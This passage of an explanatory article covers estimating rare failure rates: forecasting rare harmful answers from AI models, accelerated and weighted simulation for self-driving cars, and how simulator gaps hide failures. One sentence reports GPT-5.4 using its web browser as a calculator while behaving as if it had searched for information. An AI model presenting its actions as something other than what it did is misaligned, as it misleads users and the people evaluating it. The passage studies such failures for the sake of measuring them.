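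This approach could show that a correction has made a failure rarer without removing it. If each of 100 test requests still has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the harmful answer after the correction, a test with one answer per request has a 90 per cent chance of showing no failures. Among 100,000 such requests, about 100 would still produce the harmful answer.

The forecasts assume that people will make the same kinds of request in use as in testing, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the requests differ. They also did not check forecasts for more than a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The ten highest scores depend partly on luck. Someone has to name a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability, so the method can't forecast a failure nobody has thought of.

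### Making rare events common in simulation

Accelerated testing avoids the need for Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles of test driving. Engineers make dangerous situations more frequent in a simulator, then correct the results for how rare those situations are on real roads.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close in one out of 100,000 encounters. Engineers set the simulator so that this happens in half of them. In 1,000 simulated encounters, there are 500 such manoeuvres, and the self-driving car crashes in five. Each crash then counts as its real frequency divided by its simulated one, (1/100,000)/(1/2), or 1/50,000. The estimated crash rate is

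5 × (1/50,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 10 million encounters

Without the change, the simulator would need about 50 million encounters to produce five crashes.

The calculation requires the true frequency of dangerous manoeuvres. If they happen once in 20,000 encounters instead of the assumed once in 100,000, the real crash rate is five times the calculated one. The simulator must also reproduce the car and other drivers accurately. Williams and colleagues ran into this problem with language models. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. They predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, mainly because their simulated environment differed from the real one.

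If a simulator has no trams, it produces no tram crashes to weight, and their estimated rate stays at zero however many times it runs. Li and colleagues, who use the same kind of weighting for AI tests, require that the ratio between real and test frequencies be known and have an upper limit. An event with a test frequency of zero has no such ratio. Simulating one car at a time can also miss problems that arise from many cars at once. Engineers could simulate a single Waymo car at a dark traffic light any number of times without seeing thousands of cars waiting for the same remote agents.

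Engineers can look for situations missing from the simulator by taking a random sample of recorded drives and checking whether the simulator could have produced each situation in them. If it couldn't have produced 3 out of 1,000, roughly 0.3 per cent of real situations are outside the model, and the estimated crash rate doesn't cover them. If the true crash rate is one in 10 million, that 0.3 per cent could account for most of the crashes.
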